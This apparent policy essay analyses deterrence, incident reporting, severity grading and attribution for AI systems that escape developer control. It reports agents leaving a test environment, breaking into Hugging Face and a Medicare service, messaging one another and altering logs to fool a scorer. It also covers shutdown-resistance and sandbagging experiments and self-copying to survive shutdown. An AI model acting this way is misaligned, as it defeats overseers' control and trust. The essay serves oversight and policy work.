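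Copying weakens the threat further. Suppose a system defies its operators and copies itself, with an 80% chance that a copy survives the shutdown and continues the work. If the system's objective does not distinguish between the original and a copy, its expected loss from shutdown drops from 100 to 20. A system that complies makes no copies, so it would still lose 100 if it were shut down.

| Situation | Expected loss after defiance | Expected loss after compliance | Force of the threat |
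|---|---|---|---|
| Weak assurance (*q* = 0.5) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Strong assurance (*q* = 0.05) | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Strong assurance, copies likely to survive | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Weak assurance, copies likely to survive | 12 | 50 | −38 |

A threat has negative force when the system does better by defying it, as in many of the shutdown experiments. In Schlatter and colleagues' maths test, compliance led straight to shutdown, so any model that treated shutdown as a loss had a reason to resist. Such experiments measure how models respond to a loss they can escape only by disobeying. They provide little evidence about threats that come with an assurance that compliance will prevent the loss. The knowledge test in Zhang and colleagues' study comes closer to testing such a threat, because agents could avoid deletion by scoring badly.

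Punishment is also a poor deterrent when it falls on those who comply. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pool and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The agents often punished the wrong player, and some targeted the most conspicuous contributor.

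Lowering *q* for a real AI system would be difficult. Developers replace their models every few months, however well the models behave. A system that admits to a hidden goal also gives its developer a strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, so the assurance is weakest for systems with hidden goals, which need it most. A milder fate after compliance would help. For example, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of its publicly released models (the numbers that define a trained model) for as long as the company exists. Such a promise would change a model's behaviour only if the model treats storage as better than deletion.

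None of this applies when the harm is accidental. When many trading agents drain a market by bidding against one another, no agent is choosing whether to comply, so changing *p* or *q* has no effect. The coding agent that deleted a live environment at Amazon was carrying out a repair, so a threat to punish rebellion would have been irrelevant.

### Rights and deals

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights so that they have something to lose. They model humans and an advanced system with different goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They argue that a right to protection from needless harm would change little, but that rights to own property, make contracts and sue would change more because they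 would allow a long series of small trades. A system that attacked people would give up the gains from all its future trades, and a court could punish a system that owned property by taking it away.

Threatening to take an AI system's property works only if trade is worth more to the system than a takeover. That may be true of a system that still needs human workers and suppliers, but one that can do without them has much less to gain from peace. A hostile system could also use its property to buy computing power, which would make it harder to contain. If the system has copies, a court that freezes one copy's account may leave the others with money.

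*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) makes a narrower proposal, for deals with a system that secretly pursues its own goals but is too weak to take over and may soon be replaced by a newer model. Because its prospects are poor, the system might accept a modest reward for revealing its goals or doing honest safety work. Such a deal rewards compliance instead of punishing defiance.

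The bargain would be hard for either side to trust. A developer cannot easily verify that a system has disclosed everything, and rewards for confessing may encourage false confessions. The system has no legal recourse if the developer breaks the agreement. The offer might also be a test, because researchers routinely put models in invented situations. An outside trustee could hold the reward, which would make the developer's promise more credible but would not make the disclosure easier to check.

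### Deterrence by denial

Gruetzemacher would rather make a takeover look unlikely to succeed. If people can always shut down power stations by hand, for instance, a system planning to seize control faces greater uncertainty. Secure supplies of food and medicine would also help, because governments that can survive a network shutdown are more likely to order one, which makes the threat of containment credible. He claims this deterrent effect only for adversarial cases.

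Denial has a major advantage over punishment because a barrier that holds will stop even a system that never noticed it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested software that refused harmful actions before they took effect, so by design no offences occurred. The agents made 37 attempted offences in five runs, compared with 191 committed offences in five runs without enforcement. The refusals may have discouraged some attempts as well as blocking them, although results varied widely between runs.

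A system that expects to be shut down anyway may still try a plan that is unlikely to succeed, because failure would leave it little worse off. A more patient system might wait for better odds, and one that overestimates its abilities will try regardless. The defences then have to work as physical barriers, whether or not they deter the system.

### What punishing an AI system could achieve

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch asked whether criminal law should apply to AI systems themselves. They were interested in cases where a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no individual is clearly to blame. They thought the law could coherently punish the system, but they preferred modest changes to the criminal law and wider civil liability for people, which would disrupt the legal system less.

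Retribution means giving offenders what they deserve, so it requires someone who deserves blame. Abbott and Sarch note that the law already convicts companies, which have no minds of their own. But courts usually find a company's guilty intent in its employees, and in the hardest AI cases there may be no such employee. Punishing the AI system could still express public condemnation on behalf of the victims, but it could also give the people who built the system a scapegoat.

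Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, defend deterrence alone, without relying on blame. They argue that a trading agent that maximises profit will count a fine as a cost, even if nobody can meaningfully blame it for manipulating a market. Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour fits this account, including the drawback that a small fine can make the violation look worthwhile. But a fine deters a system only if the system's objective includes the money, and a developer can arrange that more easily before release than an agency can after the system has escaped.

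Penalties during training alter the model instead of threatening it, but they can also go wrong. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares them with what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend. It cites experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

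Incapacitation removes the ability to offend, and it is much the easiest of the three purposes to defend for AI. Shutting a system down stops it whether or not it deserves blame, heard a warning or treats shutdown as a loss. It can also work on a larger scale than any prison could. Ozer and colleagues found that the model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure on the agent together explained about 5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of runs, and the next version they tested, Claude Opus 5, cheated in 2%. A developer that withdraws a bad version can therefore remove the same fault from every copy it runs, but copies on other people's servers keep the fault until someone finds them.

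## Detecting, reporting and grading incidents

Nobody can shut down an escaped copy or withdraw a bad version until someone notices the problem. Two incidents in 2026 show how long that can take. In both, OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's computers, without being asked to, while working on tasks OpenAI had given them. The known damage was small and OpenAI could still end the agents' runs, so both count as control incidents.

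### The Hugging Face breach

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training use the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
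| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that it can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the crash of an internal software server | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | The leaders responsible for incident response do not yet realise how much the agents are communicating |
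| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI still does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | Hugging Face does not know whose model it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI wants to know whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about odd activity inside OpenAI starts an investigation | OpenAI sees no link with Hugging Face |
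| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and the two companies compare notes | Both companies know |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges its models' role | The public knows |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI noticed that its agents had got out. In its announcement, quoted on Willison's blog, Hugging Face described the model behind the attack as "still not known". According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI found out only after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI discovered the breach a week after it happened.

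A reporting deadline would have changed nothing at the end of this sequence, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. The chance to respond sooner came in late June and early July, when OpenAI's staff had evidence but treated it as an ordinary computer fault. They took the server offline and, within about a day, reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software, which had the report by 6 July. But the news that agents were working together to exploit such flaws did not reach even OpenAI's own incident leaders. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

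### The Medicare breach

The other case, the Medicare breach, took much longer to become public. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

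Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email in a daily check at 2.12 pm the next day and confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting, Services Australia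 first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, though OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first message.

| Interval | Length | Would a deadline for developers have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 days | No, because the clock starts when the developer finds out |
| OpenAI's record to its email | 29 days | Yes |
| Email to someone reading it | About 36 hours | Only if the rule named a contact point with staff on duty |
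| Reading to the prime minister's office | About 8 days | No, this delay was inside the government |

If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 24 hours of discovering the breach, its email would have arrived on 13 August, 28 days earlier than it did. About 64 of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it would have remained, most of them before OpenAI itself knew. That does not excuse OpenAI for taking 29 days to report the breach after discovering it. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

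Reporting one incident can also help developers detect others sooner, an effect that a timeline of a single case does not show. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to search its old records. Other developers searched too, and Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that similar incidents soon came to light at other firms, which had not previously discovered or disclosed them. If OpenAI had circulated a warning about its agents in early July, some of these searches might have started weeks earlier.

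### Existing duties to report

Nuclear safety had a problem similar to the Hugging Face one. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had told anyone abroad about the accident. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Public health has a similar treaty, the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers. The AI rules are newer and apply to companies instead of states.

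| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must foreign governments be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | An accident that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | Yes, directly or through the IAEA |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | An event that may become a public health emergency of international concern | 24 hours after the state has assessed it | WHO | Not by the state itself; WHO can pass the information on |
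| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not outside the EU |
| California, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a public safety authority | No |
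| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |

The differences in deadline matter less than they seem to, because none of the three AI rules would have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia anything. California's and New York's rules would probably not have required a report on the Medicare breach, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach is less clear-cut, because California's rule also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents' behaviour met that test.

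Europe's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches fits both cases better. Counting from the day OpenAI is known to have been aware of each incident, a report on Hugging Face would have been due by 25 July and one on Medicare by 17 August. But the AI Act regulates models on the European market, and the model that did most of the hacking in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it is doubtful that the reporting duty covers it. This gap matters because developers usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards.

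The older treaties are better designed in several ways. The nuclear convention and the health regulations both require every state to keep a contact point that is reachable at all times, which would have prevented OpenAI's email from sitting in an inbox for a day and a half. Both also put the duty to report on governments, so information can cross a border even if the company responsible would prefer to keep quiet. An AI treaty would need to require the developer to tell its own government and that government to tell the others.

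The health regulations also include a practical test for what to report. For most events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it might lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, they must report it. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it was unusual and had already crossed a border, so a similar test for AI would have required a report. The California and New York definitions mostly require deaths, injuries or huge losses.

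OpenAI's reason for waiting is worth addressing, since early reports are often wrong and a false alarm can embarrass everybody. The nuclear convention allows for this by having a state report the time, place and nature of an accident at once and supply the rest as it learns more. The European code similarly calls for an initial report, regular updates and a final report after the incident is over. For an AI incident, the first message might only need to list the model, the systems it reached, whether it is still running, and the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, which are useful for comparing cases across countries afterwards but too many to ask for in the first hour.

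### Near misses

The alert of 5 July shows why the trigger for reporting matters. By then, agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers. Some had also used Hugging Face users' exposed access keys in May, but none had yet broken into the company's live systems. If a rule had covered this near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have produced a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, when OpenAI worked out what had happened anyway.

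People who collect AI incidents disagree about whether to include near misses. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm" events. Another collection, AIAAIC, includes only events that have become public. By that definition, the Medicare breach was not an incident until September, which makes the definition ill-suited to efforts to shorten the delay. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, treats coverage of near misses and precursors as a separate criterion for judging a country's reporting system, alongside an official channel and a legal duty to report.

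Aviation has the most experience with incident reporting. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the international rules on aircraft accidents, under which states investigate near misses without assigning blame, on the reasoning that pilots and engineers will report their own mistakes only if it is safe to do so. Fining developers for losing control of their AI systems could discourage such reports, so an AI agency would probably need to give some protection to developers who report promptly.

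A low threshold for reporting also produces many reports. OpenAI had to search billions of runs, and agents that exceed their permissions in trivial ways may be common among them. A reporting rule therefore needs a measure of severity, so that inspectors can distinguish an agent that took over a server from one that opened the wrong file.

### The nuclear event scale

The IAEA and its partners introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 so that officials could tell the public quickly how serious an event was. It has seven levels, and each is about ten times as severe as the one below. According to the Hong Kong Security Bureau's *What is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, levels 1 to 3 are an anomaly, an incident and a serious incident. Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with level 4 covering those that have local consequences. Events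 with no safety significance are called "deviations" and placed at level 0, a much milder use of the word than in Stix and colleagues' three degrees.

Assessors rate an event on three things, which the European Nuclear Society describes as the impact on people and the environment, on radiological barriers and control, and on "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should still stop an accident if one of them fails. The event gets the highest of the three ratings. An event in which nobody is hurt can therefore be rated a serious incident if all the safety systems but one failed. Failures of defence in depth alone cannot be rated above level 3, and damage to barriers alone cannot be rated above level 5. The top two levels require a large release of radioactive material.

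*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes INES as a model for AI. It reappeared as a research preprint in November 2026. The proposal is a single row in an appendix, which notes that countries classify AI risks differently, calls for an internationally recognised system, and names INES as the relevant experience. It includes no levels or criteria, so most of the work of designing a scale remains to be done.

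The report is also unclear about what the levels would classify. INES grades events that have already happened, whereas the appendix is about classifying risks. A separate American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models, much as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards. Both kinds of scale could be useful, but a foreign government could not judge how serious an incident was from the model's hazard level.

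### What an AI scale could measure

Existing AI scales mostly measure harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* covers 13 types of harm, such as injury, financial loss and damage to privacy, and an AI model rates each from negligible to catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a similar five-level scale that defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would sit near the bottom of such scales, alongside thousands of trivial events, even though governments cared about these two because of what the agents had been able to do.

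INES avoids this problem because its second and third criteria cover danger that has not yet caused harm. The sketch below adapts them. Its dollar amounts rise tenfold with each level. The line between incidents and accidents is $1 billion, close to the $1.4 billion upper limit of Stix and colleagues' mildest degree. Deaths and other harms would need their own steps.

| Level | Losses from | Control | Safeguards |
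|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Anomaly | $1 million | An agent exceeds its permissions inside the developer's systems | One safeguard fails and another stops the agent |
| 2 Incident | $10 million | An agent takes over one of the developer's servers, or briefly enters an outside system | Several safeguards fail, but the agent could not have done much more |
| 3 Serious incident | $100 million | An agent gains administrator access to another organisation's live systems | Nothing the developer controls stands between the agent and an accident |
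| 4 Accident with local consequences | $1 billion | Copies keep running after the operator tries to stop them, and responders know where they are | – |
| 5 Accident with wider consequences | $10 billion | Copies spread through several countries, and responders cannot find them all | – |
| 6 Serious accident | $100 billion | Copies run vital services, and regaining control would be extremely costly | – |
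| 7 Major accident | $1 trillion | Nobody can regain control | – |

This sketch differs from INES only in allowing loss of control to be rated up to the highest level. INES rates damage to a reactor's barriers no higher than level 5 because the barriers matter only for what they hold in, whereas permanently losing control of an AI would be a disaster in itself.

On this scale the Hugging Face breach is a level 3. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. The losses were presumably modest, so by harm alone the breach would be a level 1 at most. On safeguards it is a 3, because OpenAI's monitoring completely missed the break-in while the agents held keys to Hugging Face's live systems. It does not reach level 4, because OpenAI could still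 end the agents' runs once it looked.

The Medicare breach is provisionally a level 2. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or kept its access. An assessor might still argue for a 3 because nobody noticed the breach for 54 days, and INES allows assessors to add a level for organisational failings. The grade could also rise if more details emerge. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

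The grades depend heavily on what investigators know at the time. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have described what had happened to its servers, but it could not have said whether the agents were still under anyone's control. Japan first rated the Fukushima nuclear accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later. The IAEA advises against using INES to trigger emergency responses, and the same warning applies to an AI scale, because responders need something they can apply within minutes. An AI scale would be good for explaining an event to the public, deciding how thoroughly to investigate it, and keeping statistics.

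### When to start an emergency response

In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, no consensus on which warning signs to look for, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks. The staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June were making the kind of decision that a threshold is supposed to settle in advance.

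*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* is one attempt to fill the gap. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* summarises how the framework works:

1. Check that AI was a cause of the incident and that the incident is within scope. Military uses are not.
2. Check for a short list of triggers, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft or escape of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. Any of these should lead to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.
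3. Otherwise, decide whether to assess the incident alone or as part of a pattern.
4. Rate the harm on a five-level scale.
5. If the harm is below the threshold, check whether stopping the spread still requires countries to work together.

The second step is the valuable one, because the time for useful action may be short and no single company or government will see the whole problem. But much depends on how officials interpret "loss of developer control". The Hugging Face breach may never have qualified if the phrase means that the developer can no longer stop the system, but it qualified by 5 July at the latest if the phrase means that the system has escaped the limits its developer set. The second, broader reading seems better for a rule meant to give early warning, although it would produce more false alarms. Excluding military systems is understandable, because governments would never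 agree to report on them, and INES excludes them too, but it means that a military agent could escape without triggering the framework.

False alarms are less of a problem if the first response is cheap. A response is worth starting when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the emergency is real, *H* is the harm that a prompt response would prevent and *C* is the cost of responding. Suppose *H* is $1 billion. A round of phone calls that costs $10,000 is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Disconnecting a large data centre at a cost of $50 million would require a chance above 5%. So a single threshold for "the emergency response" is a mistake. An agency could set a very low bar for calling the other countries and a much higher one for asking anybody to switch things off. Nobody can estimate *p* or *H* with any precision in the middle of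 an incident, which is why a list of observable triggers is more practical than a calculation.

Even a perfect set of triggers only gets people to report incidents. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, writes that "reporting is not response" and notes that no US federal plan governs what happens after a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

### The limits of monitoring

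Every deadline and trigger so far starts when somebody notices the incident. In the Medicare case, noticing took 54 days, so better monitoring would have saved more time than any reporting rule. Some improvements to monitoring are easy. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had not been running them in the test environment. It is now extending its monitoring, partly by having software read its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while working on a task.

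Chain of thought also helped investigators after the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Forlini reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 that took part in the attack. Some agents had altered the logs of their own actions to convince an automated scorer that they had solved the test honestly, so investigators who had only the logs might also have been misled.

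Reading agents' reasoning may not be enough in future. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that a group of agents would have to get past all of them at once.

Another weakness, according to Somani and colleagues, is that developers do most of the monitoring themselves, with little independent checking. They recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Tests before release are of limited help because a model may behave differently once it is in use.

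Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists to find out how much outsiders could detect without a developer's help, and listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled system might leave. Some are behavioural, such as an agent doing far more than its task requires or applying the skills of a state hacking group to something trivial. The experts trusted these signs more than signs based on timing, such as days of unbroken activity, which are easy to mimic. Users' records of strange conversations are another source, and researchers have already used them to document hundreds of cases.

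The most promising place to look for an escaped AI agent is what Bollinger and colleagues call the inference chokepoint. Inference is the computing a model does each time it produces an answer. Capable agents need a lot of it, and a small number of cloud companies supply most of it, so an escaped agent would probably have to keep sending requests to one of them. Those companies could notice unusual traffic or bills, but they are not the organisations that currently watch for AI risks, and outsiders cannot see most of the data. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They want an international monitoring body, independent of developers, with arrangements to obtain data from the companies that hold it.

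The chokepoint disappears when a model runs on its user's own machine, because neither a cloud company nor the model's original developer is watching. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from device to device, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. The reporting laws in Europe, California and New York are written for the makers of the largest models, who might not know about such an incident and so have nothing to report. The first warning would probably come from a victim, as it did at Hugging Face, and the victim would be unlikely to know whose system was involved.

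## Telling a state's attack from a system acting on its own

When a victim reports an attack by an unknown AI agent, its government has to decide whether to treat the agent as a rival state's weapon or as a system acting on its own. If a rival state sent the agent, the government will respond with sanctions, military warnings or a counterattack. If the agent is acting on its own, the government needs that same rival to disconnect any copies running on the rival's territory. The government can hardly do both at once, because a country facing new sanctions is unlikely to let engineers from the government that imposed them into its data centres.

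### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which RAND put this choice to people who knew how governments handle a crisis. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in an emergency.

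In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to do.

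In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A runaway AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

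The players thought these responses were incompatible. By the second turn, all four groups considered cooperation with China vital, so a government that had spent the first week mobilising against China would have alienated the partner it now needed.

Some measures, which the players called "no-regret" responses, made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

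The players also found that the United States lacked much of what they wanted to use:

- a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI agent quickly, trace its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack
- the ability to shut down selected machines instead of all of them, with help from the companies that make them
- a back channel to China about runaway agents, set up before any crisis
- ways to deter other states from exploiting the emergency
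- a means of counterattacking the agent, with suggestions ranging from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons
- trusted communications, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care.

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, and it might serve as the back channel. The ability to trace an agent will be harder to obtain, because much of the expertise is in private companies.

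The exercises show what experienced people would worry about, but they are weak evidence of what would work. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts, and in one run the analysts made up 11 of the 12 players. Everyone played an American official, so the exercises could not test whether Beijing would believe an American account of the attack or agree to help. Two hours also leaves little time for intelligence to arrive or allies to object. The second turn gave the players a definite answer, which a real government might never get. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three European sessions, but their scenario had criminals exploiting a government-backed model, so the players knew from the start that it was misuse.

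### How sure a government should be

A simple calculation shows how much certainty a government needs before it confronts a suspect. Suppose that confronting an innocent state costs 100 units, cooperating with a guilty one costs 40, and the right choice costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the state is guilty, confrontation has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − *p*) and cooperation has an expected cost of 40 × *p*. Confrontation is better only when

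*p* > 100 / (100 + 40) ≈ 71%

| Probability of guilt | Expected cost of confrontation | Expected cost of cooperation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 20 | Cooperation |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | Cooperation |
| 71% | 29 | 29 | Equal |
| 90% | 10 | 36 | Confrontation |

With these numbers, a government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be guilty should still cooperate. The numbers are invented, though, and changing them changes the threshold. If a guilty state would use the pause to strike again, the harm from cooperating with it might be 200, and the threshold would fall to 33%. The RAND players reasoned similarly. In all four runs, they favoured more aggressive responses because they were uncertain about further attacks.

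The government should contain the attack first, because this limits the harm done while it waits for evidence. At a 60% probability of guilt, the better guess has an expected harm of 24 units. Suppose investigators needed a week to settle the question and the attack did 30 more units of harm in that time. The government should then guess now. But if isolating the infected data centres cut that harm to 10, including the disruption from isolating them, it should wait. Containment also reduces the harm from mistakenly cooperating with a guilty state. If that harm fell from 40 to 20 because the state's attack no longer worked, the probability of guilt needed to justify confrontation would rise to 83%.

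This argument applies best to measures within a government's own borders. Disconnecting a data centre in a rival's territory without the rival's consent is an attack. Even strengthening the defences around military command systems could look like preparing for war, so it would be wise to tell the rival what the defences are for.

### What evidence could settle the question

Attributing an attack requires answering several questions. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on states' autonomous weapons, distinguishes whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and warns that answering one does not answer the others. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI owned and was running the models, but nobody had told them to break in. If American investigators traced an attack to a Chinese model, they would know even less about who was responsible, because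 many Chinese models are available for anyone to download and run.

| Evidence | What it can help establish | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's records | What the agent did | The victim | They may not identify the model or its operator |
| Developer's logs | Who ran the agent and what instructions it had | The developer or the company hosting the model | The holder can withhold or alter them |
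| Model forensics | Which model the agent uses | Investigators with its outputs or a captured copy | Many people may be running the same model |
| Agent identification | Which customer account is behind the agent | The investigator and the hosting company together | It fails if the operator hosts the model itself |
| Network and billing data | Where the agent runs and who pays | Cloud and internet companies, intelligence agencies | The agent may use stolen accounts |

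Even detailed records from the victim may not show whether a state or a system acting on its own carried out an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It reconstructed the attack in hours and separated real damage from decoys, but could not identify the attacker's model. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked the company's requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines. An international team would need a similar model ready in advance.

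*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why such investigations stall. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model sees the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. The paper proposes linking the agent's actions to the account with a canary, a distinctive signal placed where the agent will read it. An investigator might put an unusual reference code in a support message, note when the agent reads it, and ask the hosting company to identify the account by searching its logs from around that time for the code.

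An operator who wants to hide can strip out or reword suspicious text. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues build the signal from something the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing it also makes the agent perform worse. In their tests, simple codes worked almost perfectly against operators who were not hiding, and the subtler signals remained after attempts to remove them.

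The method works only if the hosting company is honest, and it does not cover models that operators run on their own machines. A state planning an attack could get around it by using its own machines or controlling the company. Even a correct match identifies only the account, so investigators would still need the agent's instructions to find out whether anyone had ordered the attack.

Outsiders can learn a lot from public traces. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, partly by searching for the odd names the agents gave themselves and phrases they reused. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a web security service's public records to link some hacking attempts to groups of agents that others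 had already traced to OpenAI, and marked which evidence they trusted more. OpenAI later said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating, which is some evidence that the method works. But an attacker can imitate an agent's habits once researchers publish them.

These traces also fade. Bollinger and colleagues expect an escaped agent to be easiest to trace to its developer early on, before it acquires its own computers.

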